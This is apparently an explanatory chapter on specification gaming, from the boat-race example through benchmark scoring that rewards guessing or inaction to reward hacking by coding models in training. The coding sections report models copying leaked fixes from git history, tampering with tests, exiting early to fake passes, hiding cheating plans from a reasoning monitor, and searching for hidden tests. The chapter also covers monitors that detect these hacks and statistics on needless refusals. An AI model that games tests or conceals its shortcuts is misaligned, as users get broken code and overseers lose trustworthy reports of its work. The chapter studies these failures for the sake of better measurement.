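In the invented boat race with a 300-second limit, circling earned 1,500 points and finishing at once earned 1,000. Suppose the designer adds a potential that starts at zero, rises by 100 at each checkpoint the boat passes, and returns to zero when the race ends. With no discounting, a boat that completes the course gains a bonus at each checkpoint and loses them all at the finish. A boat that stays in the lagoon also ends with a total bonus of zero, so circling still scores 500 points more. The bonus might help an agent discover the finish during training, but an agent that compared the two behaviours correctly would still circle.

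In OpenAI's original account of the boat race, the points for hitting targets along the track were the agent's whole score, and it had no separate reward for finishing. The fault was therefore in the underlying measure. Krakovna and colleagues instead present the race as a case of badly designed reward shaping, in which an added reward for hitting the targets, which they describe as green blocks, changed the best policy from finishing to circling. The targets can look like a shaping reward because a person who already wants to finish can treat them as encouragement to follow the route.

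Because of this distinction, the two agents needed different fixes. Randløv and Alstrøm's agent needed a penalty for moving away from the goal that matched its reward for approaching it. If OpenAI had only replaced the target points with a potential-based bonus, every behaviour would have earned the same total reward, and the agent would have had no reason to prefer finishing. OpenAI would first have needed to reward finishing the race, perhaps with a small penalty for each second. The targets could then have helped guide the agent.

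Another example from Krakovna and colleagues is closer to the boat race. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. Better hints would not have helped, because the reward was based on an incorrect definition of the finished task. The definition should also have required the red block to be the right way up and directly above the blue one.

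OpenAI proposed ways to avoid specifying the whole goal by hand. The agent could imitate human players, the vast majority of whom try to finish the race. People could also rate its attempts, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of this feedback might have prevented the circling. Finally, the agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is usually to finish. OpenAI acknowledged that this inference could also go wrong. An agent trained on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might treat going off the road as unimportant even where the stakes were much higher.

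Agents can also exploit human feedback. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using people's judgements of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it.

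## Benchmarks that reward guessing and doing nothing

Most question-answering benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, so "I don't know" earns no more than a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rule helps explain why language models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

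### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, that answer earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer, because at least one possible response must have some chance of being right.

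Their correction is to charge for mistakes. The designer picks a threshold t, the confidence below which a model should decline to answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Since 1 − t is positive, answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A guess with a 0.3 chance of being right had an expected score of 0.3 under the old rule, and now has one of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8.

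| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if p = 0.3 | Average score if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual rule) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 30% chance of guessing the right answer to each of the other 40. With one point per correct answer and no penalty for mistakes, Model A, which answers "I don't know" to those 40, scores 60, and Model B, which always guesses, averages 72. If each mistake loses 3 points, Model A still scores 60, but Model B makes 28 mistakes on average, which lose it 84 points and bring its average down to −12. If the designer considers mistakes that serious, right-or-wrong grading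 has a misplaced optimum, because always guessing gets the highest score but serves the designer's purpose less well than answering "I don't know" when unsure.

Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its threshold, as some human exams state their penalties. Otherwise a model has to guess how cautious to be, and the penalty determines whether a cautious model outscores a bold one.

### Benchmarks that charge for mistakes

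Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards in mid-2025, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench, which scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a broken patch. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. But an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 points on WildBench and a fair reply containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so bluffing may still score higher than admitting uncertainty.

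*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, tests two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models first answered with no mention of scoring, then answered after being told that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
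|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first two rows, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many mistakes. A penalty of 0.1 points per mistake would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

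*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, does penalise mistakes. Its 6,000 questions cover subjects such as law, health and software, and its instructions to models say that declining to answer is better than being wrong. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model should expect to gain from answering only when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy at the benchmark's launch, at 39 per cent, but Claude 4.1 Opus led the penalised ranking with 36 per cent accuracy and a score of 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

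The two rankings now have the same leader. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79 per cent accuracy and a penalised score of 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct, including refusals. A model can therefore lead the penalised ranking by knowing more, even if another model is better at recognising what it does not know.

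A mainstream ranking now also includes a test that penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in the firm's overall index of model intelligence. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since they argued that separate hallucination tests would achieve little while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing.

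Right-or-wrong grading can also discourage developers from adopting a fix. In their 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and say "I don't know" if the two answers disagreed. The questions did not mention scoring.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score if mistakes cost 1 | Same score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
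| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every penalised score, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. The penalty also moved Claude Opus 4.5 from last place to second among models run without the check, though the researchers used default settings and did not design the study to compare models.

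### Whether grading causes the guessing

Language models would produce falsehoods even if nobody graded them. Kalai and colleagues trace the problem first to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern from which a model could work them out. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adds that a wrong answer may repeat a common human misconception rather than be a guess. Some answers marked wrong are correct but missing from the benchmark's list of accepted wordings.

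Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist through later training, which is supposed to remove them, because of how models are graded. A benchmark can influence a model when developers train on its questions with the score as the reward, or when they use its scores to choose which version to release. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives an example of the first, in which training on a set of mathematics problems gave zero reward to any response without the right number.

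There is good evidence that rewards can change how often models guess. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained several models with a reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Instructions can also affect guessing. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2 per cent of the SimpleQA questions by default but only 1.5 per cent when told to guess.

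This evidence does not show how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from benchmark scores, because outsiders cannot see how developers use those scores. GPT-5-mini's default behaviour suggests that developers can resist the pressure to reward guessing. OpenAI released the model even though it often answered that it did not know, which put it behind an older model on accuracy.

### Overconfidence and needless refusals

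A penalty discourages bad guesses only if the model's confidence reflects how likely its answers are to be right. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident in answers that are right only 30 per cent of the time. With t at 0.75, its confidence implies an average gain of 0.2 points per answer, so it will answer, but it will lose 1.8 points on average.

The four models in the 2026 study had this problem. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the models nearly always abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a model that refused every question would have beaten them. Accuracy alone would have hidden this fault in the models. The two-answer check partly corrected it, improving all four models' scores at both penalties.

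That result also shows how a penalty can favour refusal. A model that declined every AA-Omniscience question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36 at launch. It is even easier to lower the hallucination rate by refusing to answer. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Some models are too cautious in practice as well. In *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark that mixes questions a model should answer with questions it should decline, Qwen3-8B refused 36 per cent of the questions it should have answered. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half its questions, and warns that so many refusals can make a model much less useful.

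But frequent refusals are not necessarily needless. When GPT-5-mini switched from abstaining to guessing on SimpleQA, its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so most of its refusals had been sensible unless wrong answers do almost no harm. A model can also be both cautious and useful. On *Know2Guess*, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B needlessly refused under 4 per cent of questions and still scored 0.94 out of 1 for productive abstention.

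One remedy is a score that also falls when a model refuses too much. *KARL* (2026) uses a score that gives more weight to avoiding errors when a model answers often. When the model abstains often, the score gives more weight to correct answers, and a model that refused everything would have none.

No formula can settle how heavily a benchmark should penalise a mistake. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail can be useful in coding. Kalai and colleagues would still add confidence thresholds to SWE-bench. The right penalty depends largely on whether someone will notice the error. A patch that fails a good test wastes a little time, while a wrong patch that passes weak tests may reach users. Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A model that behaves well under an explicit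 rule may be less careful in ordinary use.

### Passing an airline test by doing nothing

Benchmarks for agents can have the opposite flaw and give credit for inaction. τ-bench, from the company Sierra, tests customer-service agents that talk to a simulated customer, follow a written company policy and can change a database of bookings or orders. The scorer compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. For some tasks, it also checks the agent's replies for required text.

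Several tasks test whether the agent will refuse a forbidden request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, and many of these tasks require no particular text from the agent. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that stops immediately, so it could not look up a ticket or understand the refund policy. It passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38 per cent), while an agent built on GPT-4o passed about 35 per cent.

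The idle agent passed only 6 per cent of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a slightly lower figure, 5 tasks out of 115. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that outputs all the data it can find. It passed 40 per cent of airline tasks and 9.6 per cent of retail tasks because the text check only tests whether the required words are present.

Some working agents scored far below the idle agent's 38 per cent. *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard at Princeton University, lists a run of DeepSeek R1 that cost $30.18 and passed 10 per cent of the tasks. An agent that tries to help can fail a refusal task by granting the request, which an idle agent never does. τ-bench also measures reliability as the chance that an agent passes the same task on all of several attempts. The idle agent still scores 38 per cent as the number of attempts rises, while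 inconsistent agents score lower.

This flaw is a ranking mismatch, a milder fault than the one in right-or-wrong grading. An agent that handled every request correctly would still get the highest score, but one that would otherwise pass fewer than 38 per cent of the airline tasks would score higher by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues wrote their idle agent to test the scorer, and their result does not show that any trained model had learned to exploit the flaw.

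τ-bench was one of ten benchmarks in the audit. Zhu and colleagues checked whether each task required the ability it was meant to test, and whether a passing score meant that the agent had completed the task. Seven benchmarks had problems of the first kind and seven of the second. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, a language model acting as judge accepted empty replies to tasks whose expected answer was "N/A". In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, the agent could overwrite the test files inside a password-protected archive without knowing the password. Replacing them with `assert 1 == 1` would earn a perfect score. Flaws can also lower scores: 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld no longer worked because the websites had changed.

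The audit's checklist recommends reporting how a trivial agent performs, much as Weimer advised developers to ask whether an empty program could pass their tests. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA had done something similar, by including results for a search engine.

### What changed in τ-bench

Researchers have corrected many τ-bench tasks, but mostly for other faults. *SABER* (2025) found contradictory airline policies and vague instructions, and released a cleaned version called τ-Bench Verified. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks and drops those with problems such as wrong answer keys or impossible dates. Sierra added community fixes when it released τ³-Bench. The project's notes, *tau2 bench*, report more than 75, including the removal of incorrect expected actions.

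The scoring rule that let the idle agent succeed has changed less. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares the scoring code in two releases and finds that the March 2026 release still grades airline tasks by the final database and any required text. An idle agent can therefore still pass an airline task if the database should stay unchanged and the task requires no text. For most retail tasks, the new release adds a step in which a language model checks statements against the conversation, but only 40 of the 114 retail tasks contain any statements to check.

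*AgentAbstain* (2026) avoids the problem by testing tasks in pairs. In one version the agent should act. In the other, a change to the request, the environment or the tools means that it should explicitly refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no credit on the measure that requires passing both versions. Because the response must be explicit, silence no longer counts as refusing.

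## Coding models trained on pass-or-fail tests

SWE-bench uses tests to grade finished models. Developers also use this kind of test to train new models, and each pass or fail changes how the model will work on later tasks. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) survey this practice in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*. They recommend using test results as the main reward for fixing reported bugs wherever a project has tests, and using other signals, such as similarity to the human fix, only as a supplement.

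### From a merged fix to a reward

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba describes a typical procedure in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). It starts with a pull request in which a developer fixed a reported problem, and an automated pipeline turns this into a training task:

1. The pipeline separates the developer's fix from the tests that came with it.
2. It restores the repository (the project's files and their recorded history) to its faulty state before the fix.
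3. It builds an isolated environment for the project and writes a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail.
4. It checks that the script fails on the faulty code and passes once the fix is in place.

The model then receives the problem description and the faulty repository. It reads files, runs commands and edits code until it submits a patch, and the script determines the reward.

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a small coding model at Microsoft in this way and explain how a reward changes the model. For each task the model makes eight separate attempts. Leaving out a small adjustment for length, an attempt earns a reward R of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Its advantage, A, compares it with the other attempts at the same task:

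A = (R − average reward of the eight attempts) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, their scores are the same, so the group has no effect on training.

The reward therefore applies to the whole attempt, however the model passed the tests. Step 4 also leaves a gap, because it tries the script on only one faulty and one correct version of the code, never on a wrong patch.

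### How a rare shortcut spreads

Suppose the repository still contains the developer's later fix. In one attempt out of eight, the model finds the fix, copies it and passes. Of the seven honest attempts, three pass and four fail. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so every pass has an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. Copying gets +1, while the honest attempts average about −0.14. Training will shift the model towards copying, even though it also reinforces the three honest passes.

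A simplified calculation shows how quickly copying can spread. Suppose copying passes 90 per cent of the time and honest work 40 per cent, and the model starts by copying in 1 per cent of its attempts. After each round of training, it uses the two approaches in the same proportions as in the last round's passing attempts. The odds of copying then grow by a factor of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 per round.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that copy | Attempts that pass | Attempts that pass honestly |
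|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 10.3% | 45.2% | 35.9% |
| 6 | 56.7% | 68.4% | 17.3% |
| 10 | 97.1% | 88.6% | 1.2% |

A developer who watched only the pass rate would see it more than double. The calculation assumes that honest attempts never improve, but in real training they usually do, which slows the spread of copying. If honest attempts also passed 90 per cent of the time, copying would stop spreading but would not shrink.

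*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of growth in a model with 9 billion parameters. The training environments contained each project's full history in git, a system that records every saved change as a commit. The fix was among the later commits, which a single command could list without an internet connection. The share of attempts that used a git command to reach beyond the starting commit rose from about 5 per cent at training step 10 to 99 per cent by step 200. Attempts that did so received 0.30 more reward on average. Some of these commands may have been harmless browsing, but that would not explain the rise or the extra reward.

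Models may still find the solution elsewhere after the later commits are removed. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model in many environments, describes an audit of 66 sessions after such a clean-up. In 24 of them, the model fetched the project or the developer's fix from GitHub. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models copied the missing code from leftover build folders and duplicate source directories.

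### Early reports from the laboratories

OpenAI gave one of the first detailed accounts of such behaviour in March 2025. One of its reasoning models had learned during training to pass coding tests without doing the work, for example by ending the program early with the signal that normally means success. A second model caught much of the cheating by reading the first model's reasoning. When OpenAI penalised the first model for reasoning about cheating, it could learn to keep cheating but leave the plan out of its written reasoning.

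Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, also covers reward hacking in agentic work. The model sometimes returned the values that a test expected instead of writing a general solution, typically after several real attempts had failed. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that the newest models from leading developers were changing tests or scoring code, or finding the answers used to check their work.

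These reports showed that the behaviour occurred in leading models. They did not measure how much faulty tests, leaked answers and other weaknesses in the environments each contributed to it.

### Tests that reward wrong patches

The Qwen team divides errors in test-based rewards into false positives, where a wrong patch passes and training reinforces a mistake, and false negatives, where a correct patch fails and training discourages good work. Some of the team's tests, for instance, required output containing a typo and would penalise a model that spelled the word correctly. Some task descriptions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions that the model could not read.

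To filter out such tasks, the team built a judge, a language model that explores the environment, runs commands and reads the tests. It decides whether the description is clear enough to work from and whether the tests check what the description requires. The team compared its verdicts with human labels using the F1 score, which combines how often a verdict is right with how many of the relevant cases the judge finds. The judge scored 90.8 out of 100 on clarity and 81.2 on whether the tests matched the description when it was given worked examples and the developer's fix. The second score was 75.0 without them.

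Tasks that a Qwen model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it often solved. A developer who keeps the unsolved tasks because they look difficult may waste computing time on tasks that no correct patch can pass. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on the SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro benchmarks but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

False positives are common in public training data. Liu and colleagues had a language model write plausible but wrong patches for 17,861 tasks that had already passed the usual check with the faulty and fixed code. On 5,351 of them (30.0 per cent), a wrong patch earned the full reward. In one task, a program had to process every file in a directory whose type matched the user's settings. The wrong patch always looked for `.md` and `.rst`, the two types in the example, and passed because the tests never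 tried another type.

Liu and colleagues then measured how the weak tests affected training. They trained one model on 4,889 of these tasks with the original tests and another on the same tasks with stronger tests. After 200 steps, the model with stronger tests solved 59.1 per cent of the problems in a version of SWE-bench Verified. The model with the original tests had reached no more than 55.5 per cent by step 350. During training, the model with stronger tests had appeared to be doing worse. By step 250, all eight of its attempts had passed on 29.0 per cent of its tasks, compared with 40.9 per cent for the other model. Part of that 40.9 per cent came from wrong patches that passed the original tests.

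Most comparisons in the study are based on a single run, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. But only the tests differed between the two models, so the study provides much better evidence about the effect of a measure than the studies of coding agents in real projects could.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for tasks that a model could deliberately cheat on. Rajan gave a language model the problem, the tests and part of the correct fix, and had it try to write a patch that passed the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch beside the correct fix and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently on at least one input. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (22.4 per cent) were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs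 was 57.8 per cent.

These are shares of benchmark tasks, and a difference in behaviour is not always a mistake. With Sonnet 5.5, only 21.8 per cent of tasks had a patch that disagreed with the fix on an input mentioned in the problem description. On R2E-Gym, a collection made for training, Rajan could determine whether a task was hackable in only 16 cases, and between two and four of those were. The attackers also had the advantage of seeing the grading tests, which a model in training usually cannot see.

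A second part of the audit examined the data used to train an open coding model. The model's makers had trained it to imitate 5,016 recorded attempts, kept because their patches passed the tests. Rajan checked 873 of the patches that differed from the correct fix. On a case described in the task, 19.4 per cent of the 873 gave a different result from the correct fix. A language model reviewed these and judged 6.9 per cent of the 873 to be wrong. Other model reviewers put the share between 6.4 and 10.5 per cent, and no person checked the labels. The training examples included cheating as well as honest mistakes. One patch made an exception for the exact path that the test used, and another detected the test's supposedly random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table.

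### Which shortcuts went with success at Qwen

The Qwen team had already removed later commits from its training repositories and cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it. It then checked attempts by one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. On average, the model passed 59.99 per cent of the time.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate | Difference from average, in points |
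|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Tampering with what the tests expect | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |
| Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |
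| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |

In this hardened environment, attempts that tampered with the tests passed less often than average, while attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed more often. The team concludes that its clean-up made several known tricks less effective, but that a model could still gain by actively searching for answers.

The table does not show that tampering was ineffective. A model may tamper mainly when it is stuck, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with its special cases. Suppose honest attempts at one hard task pass 10 per cent of the time and tampering passes 40 per cent. Tampering would look unsuccessful beside the overall average of 60 per cent, but training that compares attempts at the same task, as Kim and colleagues' method does, would still reinforce it on that task. The correlations in the Qwen data are also weak, ranging from −0.113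 to +0.054 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Since the clean-up had not been enough, the team added a monitor to the training loop. It checks the record of each attempt for patterns such as opening the original pull request or searching for the commit with the fix, and lowers the reward when it finds one. After each stretch of training, another model reviews a sample of attempts, especially those that passed or triggered the monitor, and adds any new shortcuts to the patterns the monitor checks for.

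The next table compares training with and without the monitor. A hacked solution passes the tests but triggers the monitor, and a clean solution passes without triggering it.

| Benchmark | Clean, no monitor | Clean, with monitor | Hacked, no monitor | Hacked, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% | 64.98% | 41.35% | 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% | 66.33% | 23.76% | 0.84% |
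| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% | 50.27% | 20.61% | 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% |

The paper's introduction attributes these results to both the quality judge and the monitor, but the comparison varies only the monitor, so it cannot show how much the judge contributed. The ordinary pass rate, which counts both clean and hacked solutions, fell from 68.79 to 61.09 per cent. A developer choosing between the two models by pass rate would have picked the one that cheated on more than a quarter of the problems.

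The fall in hacked solutions is partly built into the method, because the monitor that penalised shortcuts in training also counted them afterwards. A shortcut missing from its list would count as a clean solution. Model-based judges also miss hacks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) found that the best model available in January scored 63 per cent at detecting them, and only 45 per cent when shown one attempt at a time. The Qwen team's regular reviews should have reduced this problem, and undetected cheating probably does not explain all of the 20-point rise in clean solutions.

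A more independent check would test both models where they cannot look up the answers. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding model, ran such a test on finished models in June 2026. Liu and colleagues report that, without access to project history and the web, one leading model's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent.

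### Searching for answers that were not there

A model that learned in training to look for leaked answers may keep looking after the leaks are gone. Gui (2026) tested this in November, in *Coding or Cheating?*, with 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui removed the later commits and their stored data, blocked the internet and allowed the models only to read files and propose a patch. Eight models from five Chinese developers attempted each task three times.

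Nearly all of them searched for an answer on at least some tasks. Gui sorts the searches into three levels:

- **Looking for later commits.** The model checks other branches of the project, or tries to download the newest version.
- **Searching git's internal storage.** It looks for deleted commits that no branch refers to any more.
- **Searching the rest of the computer.** It looks through system folders, installed packages and temporary files for another copy of the code or for the hidden tests.

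In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to fix a timing error in Linux's networking code. It went through all three levels, found nothing and used its own plan. GLM-5.3-Flash, working on a video decoder, recalled that the project had already fixed the bug and tried to download the corrected file. It checked whether the connection really was down, looked for other branches and then worked out a fix from the code. Models searched more often on tasks where a model's results varied widely between attempts, which Gui takes as a sign of difficulty. They didn't search at all on two of the easier tasks.

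Gui argues that this is a shortcut learned in training environments that leak the answer, and "not a sign of intelligence". The study tested finished models and did not train any, so it cannot confirm this. The best support comes from Liu and colleagues, whose model came to use the project's history in almost every attempt when that history contained the answer.

One of Gui's models, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, searched for answers even though its developer, Xiaomi, writes in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that it removed later commits from its training repositories. The model is not a clear counterexample, because the same report describes agents still finding leaked answers by downloading newer releases and copying fixes from them. According to the title of a Vals AI analysis that Gui also cites, two thirds of MiMo V2.6's coding tasks leak the answer.

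EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, however, reports that reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models do not readily transfer the habit from one coding problem to another, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models do so more easily. Ability also seems to matter, since a model that has been rewarded for searching for answers still needs some skill to search well. When Liu and colleagues left the answers accessible during evaluation, a model with 27 billion parameters exploited them in 19 of 60 attempts, and a model with 9 billion did so much less often.

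Some of the behaviour may also come from ordinary programming practice. A developer who has to fix a bug in an old copy of Linux would sensibly check whether someone has already fixed it. As Gui describes the instructions, they asked the models to reason step by step and did not rule out looking for an existing fix. Gui accounts for this to some extent by treating a routine look at the full history as honest work. Searching the disk for hidden tests is much harder to defend. (Whether models know that they are defeating the purpose of a task is a question for the next section.)

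As a baseline, Gui ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same tasks. Its only suspicious action was querying installed packages on one task, and it had good reason to, because the task concerned a build problem. All the models had the same tools and instructions, so the differences probably come from training. Claude's training may have had fewer leaks, penalised searching or differed in some other way, but outsiders cannot tell which.

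### Whether a fixed reward can last

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers must keep updating the tests and monitors along with the model. Its experiments support part of this conclusion. Without the monitor, the reward could stop guiding the model towards honest work late in training, with the pass rate still rising while clean solutions fell sharply.

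But the monitored run differed in two ways, because it had a monitor and the team kept adding to the monitor's list. No run used a monitor with a fixed list, so the comparison cannot show that the updates were necessary, and a good list from the start might have worked as well.

The paper's experiment with web pages has a similar limit, since it did not compare a fixed judge with one that changed during training. Judges that read the code or looked at still images could give longer code a higher score even when it was no better, and models trained on them raised their scores by writing more and more code. A judge that operated the page in a browser avoided this problem and led to better results, but that gain came from choosing a better kind of judge.

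A fixed rule worked in a smaller study. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) trained models on programming puzzles with a weak test they could exploit, and applied a stronger check to every solution that passed. When a caught hack earned the same reward as an ordinary failure, the final rate of successful hacking still ranged from 1.37 to 21.09 per cent across three runs. When the reward for a caught hack was as far below that for a failure as the reward for a pass was above it, hacking disappeared in all three runs.

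If a caught hack is penalised no more than a failure, a model that is about to fail loses nothing by trying one. With the larger penalty, trying a hack lowers its expected reward. This matters for current practice because the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that gives hacked solutions a reward of zero. The Beam developers do not rely on the judge alone, since they also test each patch in a separate environment and remove later commits. But the puzzle study had a reliable way to catch hacks, so it shows that a fixed reward can withstand hacking when the check behind it is sound, which is rarely certain for a large software project.

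The Qwen team also cites a result about proxies and Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as intended. The theorem still allows a sound reward for a particular task. If a function only has to sort lists of up to three whole numbers, each between 1 and 10, a test can try all 1,111 possible lists, including the empty one. Repairs to large projects can seldom be tested this completely, but that limit is practical and does not follow from the theorem.

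Rajan's audit provides better evidence that a set of tests can become less adequate over time. With the same tests and instructions, replacing the attacker with a newer model raised the share of hackable tasks from 22.4 to 57.8 per cent. A developer who reuses old tests to train a stronger model therefore has good reason to check them again. Updating the tests automatically is also risky. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9 per cent of those tests failed on the correct fix. Using them in training without first checking them against the correct fix would have penalised the model for solving the problem.

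## Tests that contradict the instructions: is the measure or the agent at fault?

Fixing a test that accepts wrong patches does not settle whether the test or the model was at fault when the model exploited it. One view is that the score was at fault, because the model did what it was scored on. This is plainly right for GenProg, which had no intentions and no knowledge of what a web server was for. It also fits Russell and Norvig's definition of rationality, which leaves out the designer's purpose. The opposing view is that a language model can read the request. If it understands that a user wants a working discount function and then writes code that passes the test without working, the model is at fault however poor the test was.

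Finding fault here means working out whether developers should change the test, the training or how the model makes decisions, and it need not involve moral blame. The first section suggested scoring the bad behaviour by the measure in use. A high score suggests that the measure is at fault, and a low score suggests that the agent is. This method gives two answers when an agent's tests contradict its written instructions.

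### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, created such disagreements on purpose. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of smaller programming problems, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests. A "one-off" change replaces one expected value with a wrong one. A "conflicting" change keeps the original check and adds a second that contradicts it. For the shop's discount function, a conflicting test might look like this:

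```python
def test_large_order():
    assert bulk_price(100, 10) == 90
    assert bulk_price(100, 10) == 95
```

An ordinary function cannot return both prices for the same order. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also ran the altered tests on the original fix and the unrepaired code, and discarded any test that either version passed.

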